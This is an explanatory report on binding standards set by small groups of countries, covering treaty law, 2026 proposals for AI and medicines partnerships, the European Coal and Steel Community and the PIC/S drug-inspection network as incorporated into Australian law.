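# Binding standards set by small groups of countries: drug supply chains, AI safety and the question of legitimacy

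## What a standard-setting partnership is and why countries are considering one

A standard is a written specification of how to make, test or run something. Most standards are voluntary, and companies follow them because customers expect it or it makes trade easier. A standard becomes binding when there is a legal duty to follow it, usually because a law or contract refers to it. Governments often agree standards in global bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the United Nations, which are open to all or nearly all states. In a standard-setting partnership, a few states agree common rules for one sector, such as medicines or artificial intelligence, without waiting for the rest.

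Trade lawyers call agreements of this kind "plurilateral", a category between bilateral and multilateral. *Plurilateralism* (Dimitropoulos, Chen and Chaisse, 2025) uses the term for sector-specific agreements among a smaller set of members within an international organisation or a broader multilateral framework. The proposals that drew attention in 2026 go further, because their supporters want the small group to decide for itself, with no global body above it.

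### From a written standard to a penalty

Medicines show how a technical document becomes binding. Two standards apply to metformin, a common diabetes tablet, when it is sold in the European Union. The European Pharmacopoeia, a reference work of quality specifications, sets purity limits and test methods for the active ingredient. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers the factory, including cleanliness, staff training, record-keeping and what to do when a batch fails a test. GMP exists because an inspector who tests a handful of tablets learns little about the million others in the batch.

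Both documents are binding only through EU medicines law. A manufacturer needs a licence, must follow GMP to keep it, and must use ingredients that meet the pharmacopoeia's specification. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, meaning that the law makes an outside document binding by naming it instead of copying it out. If the law refers to the current edition rather than a fixed one, the duty changes whenever the experts who write the standard revise it, which gives them a share of the power to make law.

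Inspectors from a national medicines agency then visit the plant, read the batch records and check whether the plant follows the rules. If the plant passes, the agency issues a GMP certificate. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, a firm or a country meets a standard. If the plant fails badly, the agency can suspend its licence, stop sales and order a recall. A European agency has no power over an Indian plant's licence, but it can keep the plant's tablets out of Europe, which may hurt an exporter as much. Some countries also agree on mutual recognition, under which each accepts the others' inspections as its own, so one visit serves several markets.

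A partnership may supply only the common text, which is the first link in this chain. Its members' parliaments, agencies and courts then have to supply the other links. Without inspections, compliance with a rule depends on the honesty of the companies it covers.

### What a treaty can and cannot do to outsiders

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the general law on this point. Under Article 26, a treaty binds the states that are parties to it, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. Article 34 provides that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that is not a party without that state's consent. For duties, Article 35 also requires that the parties intended to create the duty and that the other state accepts it expressly and in writing.

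Article 38 leaves open one other way for a treaty rule to bind non-parties, which is by becoming customary international law. Such law grows out of a general practice that states follow because they regard it as obligatory. A handful of countries cannot produce a general practice by themselves, so a new partnership gets little help from this.

A partnership can affect states and companies that never agreed to its rules by controlling access to its members' markets. Suppose five countries sign a treaty on drug factories. The treaty places no obligation on Vietnam, so the five cannot use it to make Vietnam inspect its plants. But each of the five can pass a law that admits no medicine to its market without a certificate from the factory. A Vietnamese company could ignore the certificate and sell elsewhere, but if the five markets take most of its output, it would have to replace most of its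 sales. The rule legally binds importers inside the partnership, because each member has authority over its own territory. For the producer outside, only the loss of market access enforces the rule, and that pressure grows with the size of the combined market.

Older treaties limit what members of a partnership can do. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if two states share an earlier treaty and only one of them has joined a later treaty on the same subject, the earlier treaty governs their dealings. Article 41 lets some parties to a multilateral treaty modify it among themselves only if the treaty provides for this, or if the treaty does not prohibit the change and the change does not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. Partnership members that also belong to the WTO must therefore still keep their commitments to other WTO members,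 including the rules on when a technical standard becomes an unfair barrier to trade.

Treaty law also offers only limited remedies against a member that cheats. If a member commits a material breach, Article 60 allows the other parties to suspend all or part of the treaty or end it, either with that member alone or among all parties. It does not provide for fines or factory closures. States are free to write their own remedies into a treaty, and a partnership that wants such penalties has to do so.

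### Why the idea is current

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made the best-known recent case for small coalitions at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. His speech, published as *Davos 2026*, described "a rupture, not a transition" in world order. He said that great powers now use tariffs, financial infrastructure and supply chains to coerce others, and that the institutions countries like Canada relied on, including the WTO and the UN, are under threat. Carney thinks everyone would be poorer if each country responded by building its own fortress. He argues that sharing the cost of resilience is cheaper and that shared standards reduce fragmentation.

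Carney addressed this to the "middle powers", states with real international weight other than the United States and China. A middle power that negotiates alone with a far stronger country negotiates from weakness, and middle powers that compete for its favour weaken one another. Carney proposed "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. His examples included buyers' clubs for critical minerals and cooperation on AI among like-minded democracies, so that they need not choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the giant cloud-computing companies). He called on middle powers to combine but did not set out how an institution would work, including who would write the shared standards and what would happen to a country that ignored them. The minerals clubs would be anchored in the G7, which includes the United States.

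In the same month, the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru published a brief that came closer to a design, *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion* (Sharma, Kadiyala and colleagues, 2026). It argues for "sectoral plurilateralism", in which India would help found twelve narrow partnerships, or "blocs". Each would cover one field and exclude the United States and China, at least while it is forming. An AI partnership would join India, France, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. One for drug ingredients would join India, Germany, Ireland, Switzerland and Japan. Its members would commit to buying certain ingredients from factories inside the group, even above the world price, to depend less on Chinese supply. The historical model is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, whose institutions had real power over its members' industries.

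The brief stands out for demanding that a partnership have what Sharma and colleagues call "functional sovereignty", the authority to make binding decisions and set standards in its own field without approval from global institutions. It would have its own certification and way of settling disputes. The AI partnership, for instance, should be able to decide what counts as "safe AI deployment". Sharma and colleagues propose that a partnership has this authority if it can set a technical standard that its members adopt even against American or Chinese preferences.

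That test is demanding but incomplete, because it measures only whether members obey. An American company that sells an AI model in all four countries is an outsider, and the passage on functional sovereignty does not explain how the standard would apply to it. It is also not clear why members would keep to a standard that displeases the American or Chinese government. The proposal is to give them an economic reason, by starting where each partner contributes something the others cannot easily replace, so that each would lose more by leaving than by staying. This may work for batteries, where one country has the nickel and another the technology. It is less convincing for a safety rule, since a member can quietly stop inspecting while it continues to trade with its partners.

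The argument reached a wider Indian readership on 23 April, when the newspaper The Hindu published an article titled "Beyond Trade Deals to Building a New Architecture", according to a study guide of the same name for civil-service candidates (Choudhary, 2026). A summary by the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi (2026) says the article treats India's new trade agreements with the European Union and the United States as tactical wins that a change of politics could undo. Lasting security, in this account, would need partnerships in fields such as space, digital infrastructure and AI, with authority "to set binding standards and regulate participation". The reasoning closely follows the Takshashila brief and uses the same coal and steel precedent. The power to regulate participation is the more interesting of the two, because it lets a group use exclusion as a penalty, which a mere forum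 cannot do.

### The American and Chinese alternatives

Supporters of such partnerships want to avoid depending on arrangements led by either of the two great powers. By late 2026, each power led one that covered AI.

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, including the European Union, for which the Commission signed on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

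The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short series of statements about what the signatories recognise, believe and intend. It creates no duties, governing body or penalties, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it "a non-binding declaration of intent". Its appeal is that the signatories say they will endeavour to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. The text has no criteria for who counts as trusted, and in practice the country that controls most of the technology is likely to make much of that judgement.

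A second document, the AI Opportunity Statement, bears more directly on AI rules. It concerns wider access to AI and its development and deployment, and ITIF counts 35 countries that have signed it. It is probably the declaration covered in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which reported in June that nearly three dozen countries had committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government that has signed it would have to explain why it was then joining a partnership with binding safety rules.

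China's counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has a firmer legal form. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more states joined soon afterwards. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists all 37 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Malaysia and Vietnam.

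Any state may join the organisation, which has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its work so far seems aimed more at providing help than at setting rules, and includes training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers with buyers, and support for the UN's own efforts on AI. SESEC observes that most members have limited technical capability of their own, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation or adopt Chinese-led standards. If they adopt those standards, the standards will have spread through equipment and training, without the need for a binding decision by the Council.

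Many of the countries that a third group would need already belong to one camp or the other. Indonesia, which appears in six of the twelve Takshashila proposals, is a founding member of the Chinese organisation. Japan, a member of the proposed AI partnership, was among the first to sign Pax Silica. The Pax Silica text imposes no duties, so it does not legally prevent Japan from joining another group, but doing so would be politically difficult.

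### Can middle powers act together?

Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, is sympathetic to the idea but doubts it can achieve much. In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) points out that there is no agreed list of middle powers. The label could cover most of the G20 apart from the United States and China, though India and Brazil might refuse it. These states are "a heterogeneous lot", with different histories, interests and domestic institutions, so Patrick expects them to form shifting coalitions on particular issues rather than a single bloc. On AI, he sees the European Union's efforts to work with Brazil and India being hindered by Europe's own heavy regulation, disagreement over how to balance safety and innovation, and American pressure to adopt American technology.

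The disappointment has a precedent. In 2019 France and Germany launched an Alliance for Multilateralism, and some forty countries attended. Patrick says it failed because some American allies feared offending Washington, many less democratic states thought they were unwelcome, and the project was too European to persuade the rest of the world.

This caution applies more to a general bloc than to a partnership in one sector. Five countries that disagree about Ukraine or the UN Security Council can still agree on how to inspect a drug factory. But a sectoral partnership has to last, because a company will not rebuild a production line to suit a certificate that may be worthless in three years. The IMF's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026), by the Indian economist N. K. Singh, describes the new coalitions as small, issue-specific and often transient. India's participation is also uncertain. Shah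 (2026), in *India's middle-power dilemma*, expects any Indian move into a middle-power coalition to be slow at best.

### Legitimacy, and three questions

Patrick also worries that small clubs will displace the treaty-based organisations or split the world into rival orders. This worry is about legitimacy, the right to make rules that others have reason to accept. Arguments about partnerships often switch between three senses of the word. The first is legal basis, which depends on whether the states concerned had the power to make the rule, consented to it properly and kept within their other treaties. The second is participation, which depends on whether the people and governments who must live with the rule had a say in it, or at least a fair chance to object or to join. The third is results, such as whether medicines become safer at a cost that those affected can accept. A rule can be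 legitimate in one sense but not in another. Five rich countries that demand a factory certificate for imported drugs may be within their legal rights and may save lives, even though the exporting countries had no say. Global bodies are not legitimate in every sense either. Patrick regards the UN's legitimacy as something the world needs, but notes that many see the governance of the older institutions as illegitimate.

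The coal and steel treaty, the drug inspectors, the diamond certificates and the AI proposals differ in almost every other way, but the same three questions apply to all of them: what makes the rules binding, who enforces them and how, and what gives the group the right to affect outsiders.

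## The European Coal and Steel Community: six states give one body real power

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) in Paris on 18 April 1951. The treaty banned customs duties, quotas and state subsidies on coal and steel among the six, and created a nine-member executive, the High Authority, to run the common market. Few groups of states have given a common body so much legal power over an industry, which is why advocates of sectoral plurilateralism still cite the treaty. Its rules mostly concerned prices, cartels and output, not technical specifications, but a technical standard could be made binding in the same way.

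### What the High Authority could order

The High Authority could issue decisions, recommendations and opinions. A decision was binding in every detail, a recommendation was binding as to its aim but left the means to the recipient, and an opinion had no binding force. Decisions needed no new national law to take effect. A decision addressed to a particular company bound it on notification, and a general decision took effect on publication. The six parliaments had in effect agreed to this in advance when they ratified the treaty.

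The main powers over companies, with the limits on each, were as follows.

| Subject | What companies had to do | Maximum penalty | Role of the member governments in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supply data and accept checks | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay | None |
| Levy | Pay a tax on production, normally up to 1% of its average value | Surcharge of 5% per quarter of delay | Consulted on the method; two-thirds majority needed for a higher rate |
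| Prices | Publish prices, treat comparable buyers alike and respect any price limits | Twice the value of the irregular sales, doubled for a second offence | Consulted |
| Cartels | Make no agreement to fix prices or divide markets | Twice the turnover on the products concerned, or 10% of annual turnover if the aim was to restrict production, technical development or investment | None |
| Mergers | Obtain approval beforehand | Up to 15% of the value of the assets, and a forced separation | Consulted on the general rules |
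| Production limits in a "manifest crisis" | Keep within a quota | The value of the excess production | Had to agree |

Officials sent to verify a company's information had the same rights as the tax inspectors of the country they were in. If a Belgian steelmaker refused to pay a fine, a Belgian minister's office only had to certify that the decision was authentic before it could be enforced through the ordinary Belgian procedures for collecting debts. Only the Community's own Court could suspend collection.

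The levy gave the High Authority an income that no government could withhold. Its *Report on the Situation of the Community* (1953) called the levy "the first European tax". The High Authority could also borrow money and lend it to companies for investment.

The High Authority had weaker powers over governments. If a member state broke the treaty, the High Authority could record the breach and set a deadline, and the state could appeal to the Court. After that, the High Authority needed a two-thirds majority of the Council to withhold money it owed the state or to let the other members take countermeasures, such as restoring trade barriers. If these measures failed, it could only refer the matter back to the Council. The treaty did not provide for fines on states.

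### Who appointed it and who could stop it

The six governments jointly chose eight members of the first High Authority, who then elected the ninth. Members served six-year terms, and no more than two could come from one country. They could not take instructions from any government, or hold an interest in coal or steel during their term or for three years afterwards. Later appointments by the governments required a five-sixths majority. Each government could veto candidates, but if it did so too often, another government could ask the Court to overrule the veto as abusive.

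No government could dismiss a member of the High Authority. The Court could remove a member for gross fault, at the request of the High Authority or the Council. The Assembly, whose 78 delegates represented the peoples of the six countries, could force all nine members to resign by a two-thirds vote of censure on the High Authority's annual report, but it could not amend or block an individual decision.

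Governments and companies could challenge the High Authority's decisions in the Court, which had seven judges. The Court could annul a decision if the High Authority had exceeded its powers, broken an essential procedural rule, violated the treaty or abused its power. It could not normally review the High Authority's assessment of economic conditions, and an appeal did not suspend a decision unless the Court ordered a suspension. Companies also had a right to be heard before the High Authority fined them.

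The strongest political check was the Council, made up of one minister from each government. The High Authority only had to consult it on many questions, but needed its agreement on some. For these, an unusual voting rule protected the largest producers without giving any one of them a veto. A proposal passed with four of the six votes if at least one came from a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. In a three-three tie, it could still pass on a second reading, but only if two such countries supported it.

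### The GATT waiver and the outsiders

All six countries belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. Its central rule, most-favoured-nation treatment, required a member that gave a trade concession to one country to give the same concession to every other member. GATT made an exception for customs unions, but Allen explains in *The European Common Market and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that such a union has to remove barriers on substantially all trade between its members. A union covering only coal and steel could not meet that condition.

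The six therefore asked for a waiver, a device that WTO members later used for the trade in certified diamonds. Under the rule reproduced in the WTO's *Article XXV Joint Action by the Contracting Parties*, GATT members could waive any obligation in "exceptional circumstances" by two-thirds of the votes cast, if that majority included more than half of all members. A working party first checked that the Community's aims were broadly consistent with GATT's. On 10 November 1952 the members approved the waiver by 27 votes to 1, with Cuba and Indonesia abstaining, according to GATT's *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting* (1952).

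The waiver allowed the six to drop their duties on one another's coal and steel without doing the same for everyone else. GATT's *European Coal and Steel Community* (1957), a later review, describes narrower permissions. Italy could phase out its duties on the other members' coke and steel in stages. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could raise some tariffs they had promised not to raise, by up to two percentage points, if the six brought their external tariffs closer together at a lower general level. Members could also temporarily restrict scrap exports. In return, they had to report to GATT every year until the transitional period ended in 1958.

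Outsiders received several assurances. The High Authority undertook to act, within its powers, as if the Community were a single GATT member, and to take part in consultations when another member requested them. The waiver's preamble also drew on the treaty's aims, which included taking account of other countries' needs and keeping export prices within "equitable limits". The six accepted that GATT rulings would apply to the Community's actions as they would to any other member's. Vernon (1953), writing from the US State Department, points out in *The Schuman Plan* that the waiver only "notes" this promise, because GATT's members saw no way to bind the Community itself.

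Czechoslovakia cast the only vote against the waiver. Its delegate compared the plan to a Trojan Horse and called its aims aggressive, which was Cold War politics, but also made a serious legal argument: GATT's members could amend the equal-treatment rule only unanimously, so two-thirds of the votes should not be enough to set it aside. The French delegate replied that a waiver was not an amendment, and that this horse had open doors because other countries could join. Under the treaty, however, only European states could apply, and the Council had to admit them unanimously. Cuba raised the legal point again in 1955, and GATT's secretariat answered that the waiver power covered every obligation. The members nevertheless tightened their practice in 1956, when they asked for thirty days' notice and full consultation, and resolved in general not to grant a waiver unless it safeguarded other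 members' legitimate interests.

Sweden had more at stake commercially. It sold high-quality steel to the six and bought nearly all its imported coke from them. The Swedish government asked for compensation for losing equal treatment, and the six refused. Relying on the assurances, Sweden then withdrew its reservation and voted in favour.

Those assurances proved hard to enforce. GATT's *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting* (1955) describes widely different opinions about whether the promises in the preamble were binding. By 1957 Denmark was complaining that its importers paid substantially more for German coke, and for French and German steel, than buyers inside the Community did. The Community's steel exporters had agreed on minimum export prices. The treaty's ban on cartels concerned competition within the common market, and the High Authority's observer told the GATT review that the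 Authority could act only against excesses, not against the price system itself. The reviewers noted that prices had improved but could not agree on whether they were fair.

Austria objected to the new external tariffs, particularly Italy's, which it believed were higher than the waiver allowed. The WTO's *Consultations Requested by Austria on the Compatibility of the ECSC Harmonized Tariff* records that talks in January 1958 failed and that Austria reserved its right to raise the matter again. The waiver gave outsiders a yearly chance to question the Community and obtain data from it, which is more than most outsiders get, but it did not guarantee them a price or tariff.

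The waiver also did not settle matters with countries outside GATT, some of which had their own equal-treatment treaties with the six. In the ECSC Special Council of Ministers' *Report by the Committee on Commercial Affairs* (1952), the committee expected no cooperation from the Soviet bloc. It advised the six to ask for consent anyway and, if none came, to open the common market on schedule in February 1953. It accepted that the Soviet Union might take the six to the International Court of Justice, and that the six would probably have to terminate the old treaties.

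### The coal glut of 1958 and 1959

The Community began during a coal shortage, but by the late 1950s Europe had too much coal. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997), a history from a Luxembourg research centre, explains that cheap American coal and imported oil were taking customers from European mines. TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits* (1959) put unsold stocks at more than 14 million tons in Germany's Ruhr and 7 million in Belgium. Ruhr mines had laid off 20,000 miners.

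The High Authority wanted to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have allowed it to set a quota for each producer and restrict imports. Of the powers over companies in the table above, only this one required the Council's agreement. On 14 May 1959 France, Germany and Italy voted against the plan, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour (Laybourn, 1959, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, Le Monde). Under the voting rule, the plan would have passed if either France or Germany had supported it. CVCE's later history describes all six states as opposed to direct intervention, which is hard to reconcile with the vote Laybourn reported.

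The governments had different reasons. The French minister, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, who chaired the meeting, said that most of the ministers did not think the crisis was widespread and that a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual companies. Germany feared a centrally controlled economy and preferred its own tariff on coal from outside the Community. Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. According to TIME, the French also objected that production limits would help the Belgians by "exporting unemployment into France".

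Belgium had warned that it would separate its coal market from the rest if the Council found no solution. That evening the ministers agreed on aid. They raised the fund for partly unemployed Belgian miners from $2 million to $5 million, allowed the Belgian government to subsidise coal prices, and had the High Authority pay part of the labour costs of closing mines. The treaty banned state subsidies as one of its basic rules, so the Community kept Belgium in partly by relaxing its own law.

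The governments used a right of refusal that the treaty had given them, so they were not defying the High Authority. The drafters had let the High Authority act alone against a company that hid its sales figures or joined a cartel, but not to cut production across whole countries. A quota would have eliminated jobs in France and Germany, and the ministers in the Council would have had to answer for the losses at home. The High Authority had the expertise, money and legal means to run a quota system, but it needed the governments' consent to start one.

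CVCE attributes much of the difficulty to France, where the government no longer accepted supranational power after 1958, the year Charles de Gaulle returned to office. The High Authority still used its powers in the steel slump of the early 1960s. When the governments could not agree on a common external tariff, it issued binding recommendations that set a minimum level of protection of 9 per cent, a method the French government deplored.

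### How far the precedent carries

Advocates of partnerships conclude from this history that cooperation in one sector builds trust that can later extend to others. The founders thought so too, and wrote in the treaty's preamble that Europe can be built only through "concrete actions which create a real solidarity". In January 1953 the ECSC High Authority reported that its nine members, some from countries with centuries of conflict behind them, had almost always decided by common agreement, but it was describing its own first five months, before the common market had opened. Better evidence came later in the decade, when the same six countries founded the European Economic Community and a joint atomic energy body.

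The objection is that the six had reasons to cooperate that few other groups share. After 1945, France tried to hold back German heavy industry, first through limits on its capacity and then through an international authority for the Ruhr. By 1950, Vernon writes, it was clear to most observers that none of these measures could guarantee that German industry would not outgrow French industry. A common authority gave France some control over German coal and steel, but France had to accept the same control over its own. Countries that want safer medicines or AI models have no comparable fear of one another to hold them together.

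The Community also had American support. The US Secretary of State announced that the United States would deal with the Community on coal and steel matters, and an American mission arrived in Luxembourg within weeks of the High Authority's first day. When Brazil questioned the High Authority's powers in the GATT debate of 1955, the American delegate defended them as "fully adequate". The partnerships in the Takshashila brief would have to manage without American support, and the coal and steel precedent is no evidence that they could.

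The 1959 vote suggests both readings are partly right. After seven years of working together, France and Germany were still unwilling to give up output for the sake of Belgian miners. But the governments did agree to pay to keep Belgium in the common market, which they might not have done for a neighbour that shared only a trade agreement with them.

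## Drug factory inspection: how an informal scheme became law in its members

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme is a network of medicines inspectorates with a small secretariat in Geneva. Unlike the High Authority, it cannot fine anyone, and its members have no legal duty to follow its rules. But a drug factory in Australia can lose its licence for ignoring the scheme's guide to good manufacturing practice, because Australian law names the guide.

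### The treaty of 1970 and why it stopped growing

The network began as a treaty, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, which took effect in 1971. Ten members of the European Free Trade Association, a trade group that then included the United Kingdom, Sweden and Switzerland, had created it in October 1970. Inspectors in the exporting country visited the factory and shared enough of their findings for the importing country's health authority to recognise the inspection as its own. Graberg (2011), who chaired the network when he wrote *Inside PIC/S*, calls the convention the first mutual recognition agreement for GMP inspections.

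Eight more countries joined: Hungary, Ireland, Romania, Germany, Italy, Belgium, France and, in January 1993, Australia. No country could join after that, which the PIC/S history page attributes to an incompatibility between the Convention and European law. The conflict was over who could conclude such an agreement. A promise to accept another country's inspections affects trade, and the European Community negotiated trade agreements with outside countries as a bloc, through the Commission. By 1993, eight of the eighteen parties belonged to the Community, but the Commission was not a party to the Convention. Another PIC/S page calls the incompatibility "alleged", so the inspectors may have had doubts about it.

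The inspectorates avoided the problem by setting up a Scheme as agencies, without their governments, on 2 November 1995. Because the Scheme was not a treaty, it raised no question about treaty powers. The Convention still exists, one committee runs both, and the two are together called PIC/S. Since 2003 the Scheme has been an association under the Swiss civil code, a status that PIC/S's *Legal form* compares to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

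The informal scheme gave up mutual recognition. Under PIC/S's *Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2019), the founding text until November 2026, members shared inspection reports only if they wished to, and no member had to accept another's conclusions. The one firm instruction was to warn the others at once about a medicine that put the public in imminent and serious danger. A revised text took effect on 2 November 2026. According to PIC/S (2026), it puts more emphasis on members relying on one another's inspections, but the arrangement remains legally non-binding.

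Membership grew quickly once joining created no obligations. Graberg found it paradoxical that moving from a binding treaty to an informal arrangement had made this growth possible. The network had 39 member authorities in 2011 and 57 by January 2026, when Jordan joined. South Africa became the first African member in 2007, and other members include Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan and Saudi Arabia. The member list in PIC/S's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) also includes the regulators of Iran, Israel and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"). Inspectors from all three can sit on the same technical committee, although their governments would probably not sign a treaty together.

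The network has done less well at its original purpose. Its stated vision is one inspection per factory that satisfies every regulator, but its list of planned foreign inspections for 2023 had more than 1,200 entries. A working group asked members what stopped them from relying on one another's inspections, and the 35 that replied cited national law as the main barrier. Language, missing contact points and differing certificate formats also got in the way. The *Annual Inspection Survey* from EFPIA, the European association of research-based drug companies, still urges firms to watch for duplicate inspections and formally ask regulators to rely on existing ones.

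### How a regulator joins

An applicant must show that its inspectors work to the same standard as those of existing members. The steps below come from PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025) and, for the first step, its *Guidelines for the Pre-Accession Procedure* (2025).

1. **Pre-accession (optional).** A regulator that is unsure whether it qualifies can first spend about two years learning the requirements, with an online course, a quiz and a rapporteur from a member authority. It can remain a pre-applicant for four years at most.
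2. **Application.** The regulator submits its laws, its GMP rules and a self-assessment against 78 indicators. If several authorities share the work of inspection, they must apply together. The charge for lodging an application in 2025 was 24,000 Swiss francs, with an annual fee on top.
3. **Paper review.** The committee, on which every member has a seat, appoints a rapporteur and at least one co-rapporteur to examine the documents.
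4. **Visit.** A team from member authorities travels to the country at the applicant's expense. It studies how the inspectorate is run and watches local inspectors at work in drug and ingredient factories.
5. **Corrections.** The team reports on what the applicant has to put right, and the committee can order a second visit to check.
6. **Decision.** Every existing member must consent. The whole process should take no more than six years.

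Jordan applied in January 2021, received its visit in April 2025 and joined on 1 January 2026. Armenia applied in 2017 but learned in 2023 that it should start again, because the agency that applied was not the only one responsible for GMP. The committee can shorten the process for a regulator that two members have recently audited.

The network also reassesses existing members. The committee can suspend an authority that no longer meets the requirements and, if it does not improve, expel it if all the other members agree. Suspension and expulsion are the network's only penalties, and they apply only to regulators, never to drug companies. An expelled regulator would keep all its legal powers at home but lose the standing that leads other countries to trust its certificates, which matters a good deal to a country that exports medicines.

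### The United States, China and India

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied in 2005 and joined PIC/S in January 2011, after two assessment visits and forty years after the Convention took effect. It had a practical reason to join. Graberg quotes the FDA's commissioner at the time, Margaret Hamburg, who said that 80 per cent of the active ingredients in American drugs came from abroad and that no country could inspect the whole world alone. The United States did not have to adopt the PIC/S guide, because members may inspect against an "equivalent" text and the FDA has its own regulations. An FDA official, Kathleen Sinninger, chairs the network in 2026 and 2027, according to DDReg Pharma's *Jordan PIC/S Membership 2026*.

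For most of its history, PIC/S was a partnership without a great power. Smaller states built something useful, and the United States later submitted to their audit in order to join. This is a more encouraging precedent for middle powers than the coal and steel treaty, which had American backing from the start. But it depended on the United States needing the information, which it might not in another sector.

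China began pre-accession in September 2021 and applied for full membership two years later. PIC/S (2023) records that the committee accepted it as an applicant that November. National, provincial and other authorities share GMP supervision in China, and DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights* notes that the national regulator had to include them all in the application. DDReg Pharma still lists China among the countries working towards membership. China's admission formally requires the consent of every member, including Taiwan's regulator. Russia applied in 2020, but PIC/S froze the application in 2022 because its auditors could not travel there safely during the war in Ukraine.

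India is the most important country that has not joined PIC/S. It makes about a fifth of the world's generic medicines, according to a figure cited in Rault-Chodankar's *Domestiquer la norme mondiale*. Graberg named its absence as a gap in 2011, and ISPE's *The Growing Influence of PIC/S in Asia Pacific* later counted it among the countries showing interest. The way India regulates drugs may be part of the reason it has not joined. The central government shares responsibility with the states, which issue production licences and carry out checks. A company licensed in one state can sell throughout the country, so a state can attract factories by inspecting them leniently. Rault-Chodankar interviewed about a hundred company directors, as well as officials, between 2016 and 2021. The head of the drug authority in Gujarat, a major centre of the industry, described the authority's main job as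 getting rid of the "black sheep" and otherwise helping local firms to grow. If India applied to join, foreign auditors would examine this system state by state.

Indian factories meet PIC/S standards whenever they sell to a country that enforces them, but India has no vote on the text and its companies have only limited access to the drafting. PIC/S normally consults the public before it adopts a new guidance document, but mainly through international industry associations and those based in member countries. On participation, the network's legitimacy towards outsiders therefore rests mostly on the fact that any competent regulator can apply to join.

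### From a guide to a licence condition in Australia

Australia's way of incorporating the PIC/S guide by reference is unusually easy to follow, because the government publishes every link in the chain.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 allows the health minister to determine "manufacturing principles" for medicines. The Australian Government's *Therapeutic Goods (Manufacturing Principles) Determination 2020* (2021) contains the current principles, which require manufacturers to follow the PIC/S guide and define which edition applies. To update the rules, the government only has to replace that definition. It last did so on 26 August 2025, in the Australian Government's *Therapeutic Goods (Manufacturing Principles) Amendment (PIC/S Guide) Determination 2025* (2025), which a senior health department official signed on the minister's behalf. The new definition refers to edition PE 009-17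 "as in force or existing at 1 September 2025" and excludes three annexes, two on veterinary medicines and one on products made from human blood or plasma.

The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Therapeutic Goods (Manufacturing Principles) Amendment (PIC/S Guide) Determination 2025* (2025) sets out the penalties under the Act. Every manufacturing licence requires its holder to comply with the principles, and the head of the department may suspend or revoke the licence if a factory breaches that condition. Anyone who continues making medicines in Australia without a licence or an exemption may face criminal or civil penalties. The same document accurately describes PIC/S as a "non-binding, informal co-operative arrangement", but a manufacturer whose sterile room failed an inspection could not use that as a defence.

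Industry and Parliament both had a chance to object when the government made the new edition law. Between March and July 2025 the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator, sent industry bodies a detailed comparison of the old and new texts. Makers of sterile products asked for more time, and the government gave them until March 2026 to meet four of the clauses. The determination was also "disallowable", meaning either house of Parliament could have struck it down.

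These steps take time. The dates below come from the Australian instruments, the consultancy PharmOut's *History of TGA Proposal for Automatic Adoption of New Versions*, and Mondaq's *New Code of Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products*.

| Edition of the guide | Date of the PIC/S edition | Adopted in Australian law | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE 009-8 | January 2009 | July 2009 (mandatory from July 2010) | 6 months |
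| PE 009-14 | July 2018 | September 2020 | 26 months |
| PE 009-15 | May 2021 | August 2022 | 15 months |
| PE 009-17 | August 2023 | September 2025 | 24 months |

PIC/S published the next edition, PE 009-18, on 24 September 2026. The 2025 definition does not cover it, so Australia needs another determination before the new edition can bind a factory there.

### The trouble with automatic updates

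In 2013 the TGA proposed to close this gap by making each new edition Australian law automatically, six months after PIC/S published it. According to PharmOut, the reasoning was that PIC/S had issued two further editions since 2009 while Australian law stayed with the old one, and that changes between editions were usually small. Industry would have given its views earlier, while PIC/S was still drafting. Australian law still names a fixed edition, so the government did not adopt the proposal.

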